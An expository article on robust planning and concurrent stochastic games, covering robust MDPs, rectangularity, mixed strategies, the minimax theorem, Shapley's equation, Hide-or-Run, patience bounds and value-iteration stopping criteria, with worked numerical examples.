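# Robust planning when players act at the same time: mixed strategies and adversarial nature in concurrent stochastic games

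## Planning with an uncertain model, alone and against others

A concurrent stochastic game is a mathematical model in which several players repeatedly choose actions at the same time. No player sees the others' choices before acting, and the combination of actions sets the probabilities of what happens next. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use these games, and engineers apply them to robots, vehicles and drones that share a space. The standard model assumes that the players know the probabilities exactly. In a robust version, the planner knows only bounds on the probabilities and prepares for the worst case within them, as though a hostile player, called nature in the literature, had picked the probabilities.

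Stochastic games and robust planning were first studied separately. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) founded the theory of games that move from state to state. Robust planning for a single agent took its present form half a century later, when Iyengar, in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), and the team of Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed it independently. Work combining the two fields is recent. For example, *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) gives algorithms for games in which the players move at the same time and know only an interval for each probability.

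### One agent who knows the odds

The one-player case is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A strategy, more often called a "policy" in the MDP literature, is a rule for choosing actions. In general, a strategy may depend on the whole history and may choose actions at random, with probabilities that it specifies.

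Suppose the agent wants to collect as much reward as it can before it arrives in one of a set of target states, and suppose that it always gets there eventually. Write V(s) for the most it can expect from state s onwards. V is zero at the targets, and everywhere else it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, a state is worth the immediate reward plus the average worth of wherever the agent lands, under the best action. The usual way to solve the equation is value iteration: set V to zero everywhere, compute the right-hand side, put the result back in as the new V, and repeat until the numbers settle. Small changes adapt it to other aims. To maximise the probability of reaching a target, drop the rewards and set V to one at the targets. To make later rewards count for less, multiply the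 sum by a discount factor γ below one.

For all of these aims, the agent loses nothing by using a strategy that depends only on the current state and always picks the same action there. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), takes this result as the starting point for the robust theory. The discussion that follows returns repeatedly to when the result stops being true.

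### When the odds are estimates

In practice, planners must estimate P from data or from a simplified picture of the system, and the estimate contains errors. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to these probabilities. Course slides for PRISM, a program that computes guarantees for probabilistic models, illustrate this with a robot that can head east or south, where a small error in the estimated probabilities is enough to change which move is best.

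A robust MDP replaces the single transition function with an uncertainty set, the set of all transition functions that the planner holds to be possible. The worth of a strategy is then its expected reward under the worst member of the set, and the agent looks for the strategy whose worst case is best. The Bellman equation gains an inner minimum:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · V(s′) ]

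Here U(s, a) is the set of possible next-state distributions for action a in state s. The simplest version is the interval MDP, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. Its inner minimum can be found by sorting the next states by value. Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 0, 5 and 10, with probabilities in the intervals [0.1, 0.5], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.6]. Each state first gets its lower bound, which uses 0.4 of the probability. The remaining 0.6 goes to the states in order from worst to best, up to each state's upper bound. The state worth 0 rises to 0.5, the state worth 5 gets the remaining 0.2 and rises to 0.4, and the state worth 10 stays at 0.1. The worst-case average is 0.5 · 0 + 0.4 · 5 + 0.1 · 10 = 3. A planner using the point estimates 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 would expect 5.

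The inner minimum makes this a game between the agent and nature. Suilen and colleagues describe a construction that adds a state ⟨s, a⟩, belonging to nature, for every state s and action a. When the agent picks a in s, play passes to ⟨s, a⟩, where nature picks a distribution from U(s, a), and chance then draws the next state from it. The agent collects rewards only in its own states, and nature tries to minimize the total. The two take turns, and nature sees the agent's action before it picks the distribution.

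An agent gains nothing by randomizing when nature chooses the odds after seeing its action. Suppose a delivery robot gets one attempt and can choose between two routes. It estimates that route A succeeds with probability 0.6, but is sure only that the true value lies between 0.5 and 0.7. For route B, the estimate is 0.65 and the range is 0.4 to 0.9. A planner that uses the estimates takes B, while a robust planner compares the worst cases, 0.5 and 0.4, and takes A. Now suppose the robot takes A with probability q and B otherwise. Nature sees which route the robot took and chooses the worst odds for it, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.5q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.1q. This is largest at q = 1, when the robot always takes A.

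Iyengar proves the general result in the same way. Once nature has minimised separately for each action, every action has a fixed worst-case value, and a weighted average of these values cannot exceed the largest. So the best randomised choice is no better than the best single action. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a shorter account of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work, shows that the order of play doesn't matter either in problems with a finite horizon. If nature had to commit before the robot moved, it would set the success probability to 0.5 for route A and 0.4 for route B, and the robot would again take A and succeed half the time.

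### What nature may link

Both arguments rely on nature being able to make route A as bad as possible without affecting route B. This depends on the shape of the uncertainty set, and a set that allows it is called rectangular.

- An uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular if nature chooses separately for every state and every action. It may link nothing: the odds it picks for one action put no limit on the odds it picks for another.
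- A set is s-rectangular if nature chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another.

An (s,a)-rectangular set is a product of smaller sets, one for each state-action pair, and an s-rectangular set is a product with one factor for each state. Interval MDPs are (s,a)-rectangular. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which two actions in the same state are linked. Action a leads to a given successor with probability x, between 0.1 and 0.4, and action b leads there with probability 2x, so if nature sets the probability for a to 0.3, the probability for b is 0.6. Such links are natural when one hidden cause, such as a slippery floor, affects several actions, and they can again give a lone agent a reason to randomise. Both definitions carry over to games with several players, with the players' joint action replacing the single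 action.

Some uncertainty fits neither definition because one unknown quantity governs several states. In an example from the PRISM slides, a system succeeds only if an event of probability p happens first and an event of probability 1 − p happens after it, where p lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If p is the same at both steps, the lowest possible chance of success is 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24. A rectangular model lets nature use p = 0.4 at the first step and p = 0.6 at the second, which lowers the minimum to 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16. This guarantee is still valid, since the real system's chance of success is at least 0.16, but it is considerably weaker than necessary.

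This loss is worth accepting because the robust Bellman equation depends on rectangularity, which Iyengar describes as a form of independence, meaning that nature's current choice does not restrict its later ones. Without it, he argues, the equation's solution need not be the true worst-case value. Rectangularity also lets nature choose different odds each time the agent visits a state, although in many applications the true odds are fixed and merely unknown. Iyengar calls these two adversaries dynamic and static, and proves that any strategy that follows the same rule at every visit to a state has the same value against both. The equivalence does not extend to all strategies. Against fixed odds, an agent with a memory can do better than one without, presumably because it can learn about the odds from the transitions it has already seen.

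### Several players

In a robust MDP, the agent's only opponent is nature, an imaginary player. Adding a real second player makes the model a stochastic game, of which there are two main kinds. In a turn-based stochastic game, each state belongs to one player, who alone picks the action there. The game between the agent and nature is turn-based. In a concurrent stochastic game (CSG), often called a Markov game in the machine-learning literature, all players choose actions in every state without first seeing the others' choices.

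*A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019) describes one step of the two-player version. Both players learn the current state s, and each picks an action independently of the other. They then observe the joint action (a₁, a₂) and the resulting reward, and the next state is drawn from the distribution P(· | s, a₁, a₂). Because the outcome depends on both actions, the same action by player 1 can be safe against one choice by player 2 and disastrous against another. Turn-based games are the special case in which all players but one have only an idle action at each state, and an MDP is the case in which the same player has the real choice at every state.

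A strategy in a CSG maps the history of play to a probability distribution over the player's own actions. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action, while a mixed strategy spreads it over several. Players often need mixed strategies when they act at the same time. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each player. Together with the transition function, it determines the probability of every possible course of play, and so each player's expected payoff.

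What the players want out of a course of play is their objective. He and Parker work with four, which differ in what counts and in whether there is a time limit:

| | Within k steps (finite horizon) | No time limit (infinite horizon) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 1 if play enters a target state by step k, otherwise 0 | 1 if play ever enters a target state, otherwise 0 |
| Collecting reward | Sum of the rewards over the first k steps | Sum of the rewards until play enters a target state; infinite if it never does |

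The expected value of a reaching objective is the probability of reaching the target. Much of the older theory uses discounted reward instead. Discounting by a factor γ is equivalent to ending the game after each step with probability 1 − γ.

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, so one number describes both players' interests. Player 1 tries to raise it and player 2 tries to lower it. This model suits real enemies and also an engineer who wants a guarantee that holds whatever others do. In He and Parker's example, a drone should reach its target with at least 95% probability regardless of how other aircraft behave. The value of a zero-sum game is the payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can keep player 1 from exceeding, either exactly or to within any margin, however small.

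Shapley proved that such a value exists. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry records, he assumed finitely many states and actions and some chance of stopping at every step, whatever the players do. Under those conditions both players also have optimal strategies that depend on the current state alone. His equation has the same form as Bellman's:

V(s) = val [ R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · V(s′) ]

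The operator "val" replaces the maximum over one agent's actions. It gives the value of the one-step game in which the players choose a₁ and a₂ at the same time and the bracketed expression is the payoff.

Most encounters are not zero-sum. Suppose two vehicles meet at a single-lane bridge, and each can go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets a payoff of 3 and the second, who crosses a little later, gets 2. If both wait, they get 1 each, and if both go, they get stuck and get nothing. Neither vehicle gains from the other's loss, so there is no single payoff that one tries to maximise and the other to minimise. The standard solution is the Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. One equilibrium is for the first vehicle to go and the second to wait, since the second would drop from 2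 to 0 by going and the first would drop from 3 to 1 by waiting. The reverse arrangement is also an equilibrium, and the definition does not favour either one. As in Shapley's games, equilibria in strategies that depend only on the current state also exist in games with many players and arbitrary payoffs, a result that *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits to Fink.

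### Two robots on a grid

An example in the PRISM slides combines these ideas. Two robots start in opposite corners of a square grid, and each tries to reach the other's starting corner. They move at the same time, diagonally, horizontally or vertically towards their goals. Obstacles sometimes push them off course, so a robot that heads north-west instead goes north with probability q/2 and west with probability q/2, where q is 0.25. On a three-by-three grid, if both robots first move diagonally, they both aim for the centre square and both reach it with probability 0.75 · 0.75, or about 0.56.

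Now suppose that q is an estimate, and that the data support any value between 0.2 and 0.3. The probability that the robots meet in the centre then lies between 0.49 and 0.64, and the other joint actions have similar ranges. Putting interval bounds on all these probabilities turns the game into an interval CSG, or ICSG. The bounds no longer tie the probabilities to a single q, so nature may make obstacles frequent for one joint action and rare for the next.

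One could try to avoid the game by treating the other robot as part of an uncertain environment and solving a robust MDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) finds that this approach, in its general form, is exact when the other agents' behaviour is fixed but fails when they are also learning. A worst-case reading has a different defect, because if nature picks the other robot's move after seeing the first robot's, the opponent has information that no real robot has. The PRISM slides similarly describe a turn-based model of investors in a partly random, partly adversarial market as "too pessimistic" because its adversary is unrealistic.

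The model therefore has to keep both the hidden move and the uncertain odds. Shapley's equation handles simultaneous choices when the players know the odds, and the robust Bellman equation handles unknown odds when there is only one agent to protect. The effect of combining the two problems is much less obvious. There may no longer be a single best action, as there was for the delivery robot, and when two players are not enemies, it is not even clear whom nature should try to hurt. He and Parker remark that the combination complicates both the reasoning and "the very definition of robustness".

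## Why simultaneous choice calls for mixed strategies

A runner wants to get past a guard through one of two doors. The runner picks a door and, at the same moment, the guard picks a door to watch. A runner sometimes slips through a watched door, and an unwatched door sometimes jams, so chance plays a part whatever the two do. The runner's probability of getting through depends on both choices:

| | Guard watches left | Guard watches right |
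|---|---|---|
| Runner goes left | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Runner goes right | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The runner wants this probability to be high and the guard wants it to be low, so the game is zero-sum. As a CSG, it has a starting state and two final states, one worth 1, where the runner gets through, and one worth 0, where the guard catches the runner.

If the guard sees the runner's door before choosing, the guard watches that door. The runner then gets through with probability 0.2 on the left and 0.1 on the right, so the runner goes left and the game is worth 0.2. If the runner instead sees the guard's choice first, the runner takes the unwatched door. The runner then gets through with probability 0.6 when the guard watches left and 0.9 when the guard watches right, so the guard watches left and the game is worth 0.6.

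When the runner and the guard choose at the same time, the value must lie between 0.2 and 0.6, because hiding a choice cannot hurt the runner and the runner can do no better than when it sees the guard's choice in advance. But no pair of definite choices is stable. If the runner goes left, the guard does best to watch left. The runner would then rather go right, the guard would rather watch right, and the runner would rather go left again.

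### Finding the mixture

Let the runner go left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p. The chance of getting through is then

- 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 − 0.4p if the guard watches left,
- 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p = 0.1 + 0.8p if the guard watches right.

The runner's guarantee is the lower of the two numbers. For small p this is the second number, which rises with p, and for large p it is the first, which falls with p. The guarantee is therefore highest where the two are equal, which gives 0.5 = 1.2p, or p = 5/12. Both numbers are then 13/30, about 0.433.

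Similarly, if the guard watches left with probability q, the runner gets 0.2q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.7q by going left and 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.5q by going right. These are equal when 0.8 = 1.2q, so q = 2/3, and both are again 13/30. The runner can guarantee 13/30 and the guard can hold the runner to 13/30, so this is the value of the game.

These equations are called indifference conditions because each player's probabilities make the other's two actions equally good. If the left door is oiled so that a runner who finds it unwatched always gets through, the 0.9 becomes 1. Somewhat surprisingly, the runner then goes left less often, with probability 5/13 instead of 5/12, because the guard now watches left more often (9/13 instead of 2/3). The runner still benefits, as the value rises to about 0.446.

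The mixture protects the runner even if the guard knows the probability 5/12, as long as the guard doesn't know which door the runner has taken. If the guard sees the door before choosing, the same mixture gives 5/12 · 0.2 + 7/12 · 0.1, or about 0.14, which is worse than always going left. The delivery robot gained nothing by randomising because it got an average of worst cases. The runner gets the worst case of an average, which is never lower and is often higher, because the guard has to make one choice against both doors.

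The mixture gives the runner 13/30 against either of the guard's actions, so the runner gains nothing extra when the guard plays badly. If the guard always watched left, a runner who knew this could go right every time and get 0.6.

### The minimax theorem

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value in this sense. Write A(i, j) for the payoff to player 1 when player 1 picks row i and player 2 picks column j, and let x and y be their probabilities over rows and columns. The minimax theorem is the equation

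max over x of min over y of Σ xᵢ A(i, j) yⱼ = min over y of max over x of Σ xᵢ A(i, j) yⱼ

where the sums run over all i and j. On the left, player 1 commits to a mixture first and player 2 replies to it. On the right, player 2 commits first. The left side can never exceed the right, and the content of the theorem is that they are equal, so a player loses nothing by announcing its mixture.

With only pure strategies, the equation fails for the runner and guard, where its two sides are 0.2 and 0.6. Mixing closes the gap because a player's expected payoff is linear in its probabilities, and the player can choose any point on the line instead of only the endpoints. Garrido-Merchán stresses that linearity also makes some pure action a best reply to any fixed opponent, even in games where every equilibrium is mixed. A guard who faces the 5/12 mixture would do equally well by always watching left,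 but that predictability would give the runner a reason to change, so the guard mixes.

Since some pure reply is always best, player 1 only has to check its mixture against each column, and the search for the best mixture becomes a linear program:

maximise v
subject to Σ xᵢ A(i, j) ≥ v for every column j, where the sum runs over the rows i,
with Σ xᵢ = 1 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

For the runner the constraints are 0.2x₁ + 0.6x₂ ≥ v and 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ ≥ v, and the solution is x₁ = 5/12, x₂ = 7/12 and v = 13/30. Player 2 minimises w subject to Σ A(i, j) yⱼ ≤ w for every row i. The two programs are duals, so their optimal values are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming, and this equality proves the minimax theorem. Von Stengel's *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) examines how the two theorems are related, including the harder step of deriving the duality theorem from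 the minimax theorem.

The linear program is also safer than the indifference conditions, which only apply when both players need to mix. Suppose a runner who goes left gets past a guard watching the left door with probability 0.65 instead of 0.2. Going left is then better whatever the guard does, so the runner should always go left, the guard should always watch left, and the value is 0.65. Equating the runner's two lines would give p = 2/3 and a guarantee of only 0.633, and equating the guard's would give a probability above one. The linear program returns x₁ = 1. Simultaneous choice therefore does not always require mixing, but it does when the two players' best pure guarantees differ, as 0.2 and 0.6 did.

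### From one game to many states

The runner and guard meet once. In a game with many states, Shapley's equation puts a one-step game, called the stage game, at every state. Given a current estimate V of what every state is worth, one round of the calculation goes as follows:

1. At each state s, draw up a matrix with a row for each action of player 1 and a column for each action of player 2.
2. In the cell for (a₁, a₂), put R(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) · V(s′).
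3. Solve the linear program for this matrix, and make its value the new V(s).

In *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Sorin treats this round as a single operation on V and calls it the Shapley operator.

A small change to the runner and guard game illustrates the effect of the future. Suppose that failing at the left door still means capture, but a runner who fails at the right door can turn back and try once more, with the original rules. The second attempt is worth 13/30. Going right on the first attempt is therefore worth 0.6 + 0.4 · 13/30, or about 0.773, if the guard watches left, and 0.1 + 0.9 · 13/30 = 0.49 if the guard watches right. The stage game for the first attempt is:

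| | Guard watches left | Guard watches right |
|---|---|---|
| Runner goes left | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Runner goes right | 0.773 | 0.49 |

Its value is about 0.608. The runner now goes left with probability 0.29, down from 0.42, and the guard watches left with probability 0.42, down from 0.67. On the second attempt, both return to their original mixtures. With a time limit, the recursion ends after finitely many rounds, and the best mixture can depend on how many steps remain.

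Without a time limit, the calculation has to be repeated until the values converge, which discounting guarantees. Changing each entry of a matrix by at most ε changes the value of the matrix game by at most ε. Any error in V is multiplied by γ when it enters the stage games, so each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This argument fails without discounting, and some undiscounted games have a value that no strategy attains.

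In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, Raghavan works through a game whose value is irrational. The game has one active state, in which two players each choose between two actions. If both choose their first action, player 1 receives 3 and the state repeats. If both choose their second, player 1 receives 1 and the state repeats. If they choose differently, player 1 receives nothing and the game ends. With a discount factor of 0.5, the stage game's payoff matrix has 3 + v/2 and 1 + v/2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, where v is the value of the state. Value iteration starting from v = 0 gives 0.75, 0.977 and 1.043 in the first three rounds.

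The exact answer comes from solving for v directly. A two-by-two game with positive numbers a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has value ab/(a + b), so

v = (3 + v/2)(1 + v/2) / (4 + v)

which simplifies to 3v² + 8v − 12 = 0 and gives v = (2√13 − 4)/3, about 1.070. Every number in the description of the game is rational, but the value is not, and neither are the probabilities with which the players should mix. A single matrix game with rational payoffs always has a rational value, as 13/30 is. The square root appears because the payoffs of the stage game depend on the value, and the value of a mixed game is not a linear function of its payoffs.

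### When the players take turns

At each state of a turn-based game, only one player has a real choice. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) calls this player the "controller". Where player 1 is the controller, the stage game has only one column, so its value is its largest entry and Shapley's equation becomes the Bellman equation with discounting. Where player 2 is the controller, the stage game has only one row, so its value is its smallest entry and the equation has a minimum in place of the maximum.

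Suppose the guard sees the runner's door on both attempts of the two-attempt game. The second attempt is then worth 0.2. On the first attempt, going left gives 0.2 and going right gives the smaller of 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.2 = 0.68 and 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.28. The runner should go right first and left second, and the game is worth 0.28 instead of 0.608. Choosing the first door takes three comparisons, and neither player needs to randomize.

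Simultaneous choice makes each step of the recursion require more computation. If each player has ten actions, one update at a turn-based state requires ten expected values and a search for the largest or smallest. At a concurrent state, it requires a hundred expected values, one for each joint action, and then a linear program with eleven variables and ten constraints besides the requirement that the probabilities sum to one. The strategy also takes more memory, because it stores ten probabilities per state instead of one action. Garrido-Merchán points out that the rest of value iteration is unchanged, including its rate of convergence. So for zero-sum games with discounting, the extra computation is a linear program at every state in every round, which is a real but manageable burden for large models.

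Turn-taking also makes exact solutions easier to reach. Once both players fix pure strategies that depend only on the state, the values of the states solve a system of linear equations, so rational data give rational values. Raghavan describes a method for discounted turn-based games that starts from any pair of such strategies and changes one player's action in one state whenever this helps that player. The values can rise and fall along the way, because one player tries to raise them and the other tries to lower them. But there are only finitely many pairs and the method never returns to an earlier one, so it eventually stops, and the final pair is optimal.

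The usual methods for concurrent games only approximate the answer. Raghavan compares three of them. Shapley's method is the round described above. Hoffman and Karp's method solves the stage games to get a mixture for player 2, finds player 1's best reply to it by solving an ordinary MDP, and repeats. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method takes both players' mixtures from the stage games and calculates what the players would earn by using them forever. In Breton's tests on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state, this last method was the fastest whenever it converged, but Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved convergence only under a restriction on the transitions and the discount factor.

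### Does taking turns always remove the need to mix?

In two-player zero-sum games where the players take turns, both have pure optimal strategies, at least for the objectives used here. Raghavan credits Shapley with showing that, for discounted rewards, these strategies need to depend only on the current state. The same is true of reaching a target in a finite turn-based game without a time limit. With a time limit, the strategies are still pure, but they may depend on the number of steps left, as the runner's did.

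It is tempting to conclude that players mix only to hide their moves, so that a game without hidden moves never requires mixing. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2005), in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, show that this is wrong when the game is not zero-sum. Their counterexample has two states and no chance moves. Player 1 decides in state 1 and player 2 decides in state 2. The player in charge can "keep", which leaves play in the same state, or "send", which moves play to the other one. The discount factor is 3/4, and the rewards are:

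| Move | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 sends | 0 | 3 |
| Player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Player 2 sends | 0 | 0 |

No pure strategies that pick the same action at every visit to a state form an equilibrium. Keeping forever is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 to the player who does it. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send, which leads to a reward of 3 at every later step and is worth 9. If player 1 always sends, player 2 also prefers to send, which brings play back to state 1 and is worth about 5.1. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 gets nothing by sending and prefers to keep. And if player 1 always keeps, player 2 gets nothing by sending and prefers to keep, so the cycle of best responses repeats.

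There is exactly one equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the state, and it is mixed. Player 1 must be indifferent in state 1, so both actions are worth 4 to it. Sending is worth 3/4 of whatever state 2 is worth to player 1, so state 2 must be worth 16/3. If player 2 sends with probability r, state 2 is worth 3r + 7(1 − r) to player 1, and this equals 16/3 when r = 5/12. The same calculation from player 2's side shows that player 1 sends with probability 2/3. (By coincidence, these are the fractions from the runner and guard game.)

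The players need to mix here because of how they break ties. At the equilibrium, player 1 gets 4 in state 1 whether it keeps or sends, but player 2 gets 4 if player 1 keeps and 6 if player 1 sends. Player 2 is willing to mix in state 2 only if player 1 keeps and sends in exactly the right proportion. In a zero-sum game, how one player breaks a tie cannot change the other's payoff, because two actions that are worth the same to one player are worth the same to the other.

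This also complicates the recursion. In a zero-sum game, the entries of the stage game are enough to find both the value and an optimal mixture. In state 1 of this game, however, player 1's two entries are equal, so they are consistent with any mixture, and the 2/3 comes from player 2's incentives in a different state. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type there is another with the same stage-game entries at equilibrium but a different equilibrium, so no rule that uses only the entries can find the right strategies in both.

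Working backwards from a time limit gives some idea of what happens instead. With one step left, both players keep. With two left, player 1 sends and player 2 keeps. With three left both send, with four left player 1 keeps and player 2 sends, and with five left both keep again. The choices at each step are pure, but they follow the same loop as the best replies above and never settle. Zinkevich and colleagues propose accepting the loop as a solution. In a cyclic equilibrium, the players cycle through a fixed list of strategies, one per step, and no player gains by departing from it. This game therefore calls for mixing because we require the players to behave the same way at every visit.

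Larger games offer further counterexamples, such as the one in *A four-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria in pure stationary strategies* (2014). To see how common the problem is, Zinkevich and colleagues generated a thousand random two-player turn-taking games for each combination of two to five states and two to ten actions. Value iteration failed to reach a stationary equilibrium in some of them. Nearly half of the games where it failed, at most about 5% of all the games, had no pure stationary equilibrium. Value iteration settled into a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of the games.

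## Games in which no strategy is optimal

Both players had optimal strategies in the zero-sum games considered so far, which were either short or discounted. Without a time limit or discounting, a game may have a value that no strategy attains. The standard example is Hide-or-Run, a snowball fight that de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman analyse in *Concurrent Reachability Games* (2007).

A hider crouches behind a small hill and wants to get home dry. A thrower has a single snowball. In each round, both choose at the same moment:

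| | Thrower throws | Thrower waits |
|---|---|---|
| Hider runs | The hider gets wet and loses | The hider gets home |
| Hider hides | The snowball is gone and the hider gets home | Nothing changes and they play another round |

The hider's payoff is the probability of ever getting home, so staying behind the hill forever counts as a loss. Suppose the hider runs with probability e > 0 in every round. If the thrower never throws, the hider eventually runs and gets home with probability 1. If the thrower throws in round n, the hider gets wet only if they are still behind the hill and run in that round, which happens with probability (1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹ · e ≤ e. The hider therefore gets home with probability at least 1 − e. Since the hider can choose e as close to 0 as they like, the value of the game is 1.

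No strategy guarantees 1, however. A hider who never runs never gets home if the thrower never throws. Any other strategy, even one that depends on past rounds, has a first round in which the hider runs with positive probability, and the thrower can throw in that round. The hider's guarantee is 1 − e for every positive e, but 0 when e is 0. The best the hider can do is choose an ε-optimal strategy, one whose guarantee is within ε of the value.

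Shapley's equation does not show this drop. If v is the value of being behind the hill, the stage game has payoffs 0 and 1 in the top row and 1 and v in the bottom row. Its value is 1/(2 − v), and the only solution of v = 1/(2 − v) is v = 1. When v = 1, hiding yields 1 against either action, while any chance of running yields less than 1 against a throw. A solver that used the exact value would therefore return "always hide", the worst strategy. The entry v gives another round the value 1, which is correct only if the hider will run later.

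De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three degrees of certainty with which player 1 can reach a target. From a "sure" state, player 1 has a strategy under which every possible play reaches the target. From an "almost-sure" state, it can reach the target with probability 1. For example, if an opponent is behind one of two windows and player 1 tosses a coin to choose where to throw each snowball, each throw has a one-in-two chance of hitting, so player 1 eventually succeeds. From a "limit-sure" state, such as the one behind the hill, player 1 can only get as close to probability 1 as it likes. An algorithm can find all three sets of states in polynomial time from the possible transitions alone, without their probabilities.

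### Why taking turns removes the difficulty

If the thrower saw the hider's choice first, she would throw only when he ran, and the game's value would be 0. If the hider saw the thrower's choice first, he would run when she waited and hide when she threw, and he would certainly get home. In both cases, a pure strategy achieves the value.

In every finite turn-based reachability game, pure strategies that depend only on the current state are enough for optimal play. There are finitely many of these strategies, so one of them must have the best guarantee. In the concurrent game, the hider chooses e from a continuum, and the guarantee improves as e shrinks toward 0 but collapses at e = 0, so no value of e is best. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that in turn-based games the almost-sure and limit-sure states are the same.

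Even in concurrent games, the player who wants to avoid the target always has an optimal strategy, and Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021) note in *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* that it needs to depend only on the current state. Suppose this player uses an optimal mixture of the stage game at every state, with the true values as entries. Whatever the opponent does, the expected value of the next state is then at most the value of the current one, so the expected value after any number of steps is at most the starting value. A target has value 1, so the probability of having reached one by then is also at most the starting value.

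For the player who wants to reach the target, the mirror-image argument shows only that the expected value never falls. Play can still remain forever in a state with value 1 without reaching the target, as it does when a hider always hides.

### Patience

Near-optimal strategies may have to play some actions with very small probability. The patience of a strategy is 1/p, where p is the smallest positive probability that it gives to any action. In Hide-or-Run, guaranteeing a 99% chance of winning requires a patience of at least 100, which is modest. *Winning concurrent reachability games requires doubly-exponential patience* (Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen) shows that when several such games are linked, the required patience can grow doubly exponentially with the number of games.

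In one example, Dante must climb seven terraces to reach Paradise. Each day Lucifer hides a penny, heads or tails up, and Dante guesses which. A correct guess takes him up one terrace. If he wrongly guesses heads, he goes back to the first terrace, and if he wrongly guesses tails, he loses Paradise forever. Guessing tails is therefore like running, and guessing heads is like hiding.

In a version with two terraces, if Dante accepts a probability of failure of about ε, he can guess tails on the upper terrace only with probability about ε, since Lucifer may have chosen heads. If Lucifer chooses tails there, Dante returns to the bottom about 1/ε times before he gets through. On each climb he again risks guessing tails against heads on the lower terrace. To keep the total risk near ε, he can guess tails there only with probability about ε². With a third terrace underneath, Dante needs about 1/ε³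 climbs, so he can guess tails on the lowest terrace only with probability about ε⁴. Each further terrace squares this probability, which reaches ε⁶⁴ for seven terraces.

Hansen, Koucký and Miltersen prove that any strategy that gets Dante to Paradise with probability at least 3/4 must sometimes use a positive probability below one in 10³⁴. Lucifer can then keep him in Purgatory for an expected 10²⁵ years or more. Remembering Lucifer's earlier choices and adapting to them doesn't help Dante much. If he instead tosses a fair coin each day, he reaches Paradise within a week with probability 1/128.

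The patience required is doubly exponential in the number of states, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Every concurrent reachability game has ε-optimal strategies whose patience is at most doubly exponential. The smallest nonzero probability in a strategy with doubly exponential patience has exponentially many digits when written as an ordinary fraction or decimal. Any algorithm that prints a near-optimal strategy in this form therefore needs exponential time in the worst case just to write its answer.

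### When to stop value iteration

Value iteration's estimate after t rounds is the value of the game in which player 1 has only t steps to reach the target. For Hide-or-Run, this estimate is t/(t + 1). Programs usually stop when two successive estimates differ by less than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of one in a million, they stop at round 1,000, when the error is still about one in a thousand.

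Purgatory is far worse. In *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010) ran strategy iteration, a relative of Hoffman and Karp's method, on the seven-terrace game, whose true value is 1. Strategy iteration's estimates are always at least as good as those of value iteration.

| Rounds | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.069 |
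| 10,000 | 0.134 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.194 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.248 |

Over the last 90 million rounds, the estimate rose by an average of less than one billionth per round while it was still off by about 0.75. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen prove that doubly exponentially many rounds are always enough for both methods and are necessary in the worst case. The reason is patience, since player 1 is unlikely to win before a time limit when running only very rarely.

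Running a second sequence of estimates that starts at 1 and comes down, and stopping when the two sequences are close, does not solve the problem. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) shows why with a slippery version of Hide-or-Run. A hider who runs while the thrower waits now gets home, gets wet or stays put, with probability 1/3 each. The value is 1/2, since the thrower can keep the hider from doing better by always waiting. The hider can achieve 1/2 by running with probability 1/2 in every round, although the paper says he can only approach it. If the thrower throws, he is hidden half the time, and if she waits forever, he is as likely to end up home as wet.

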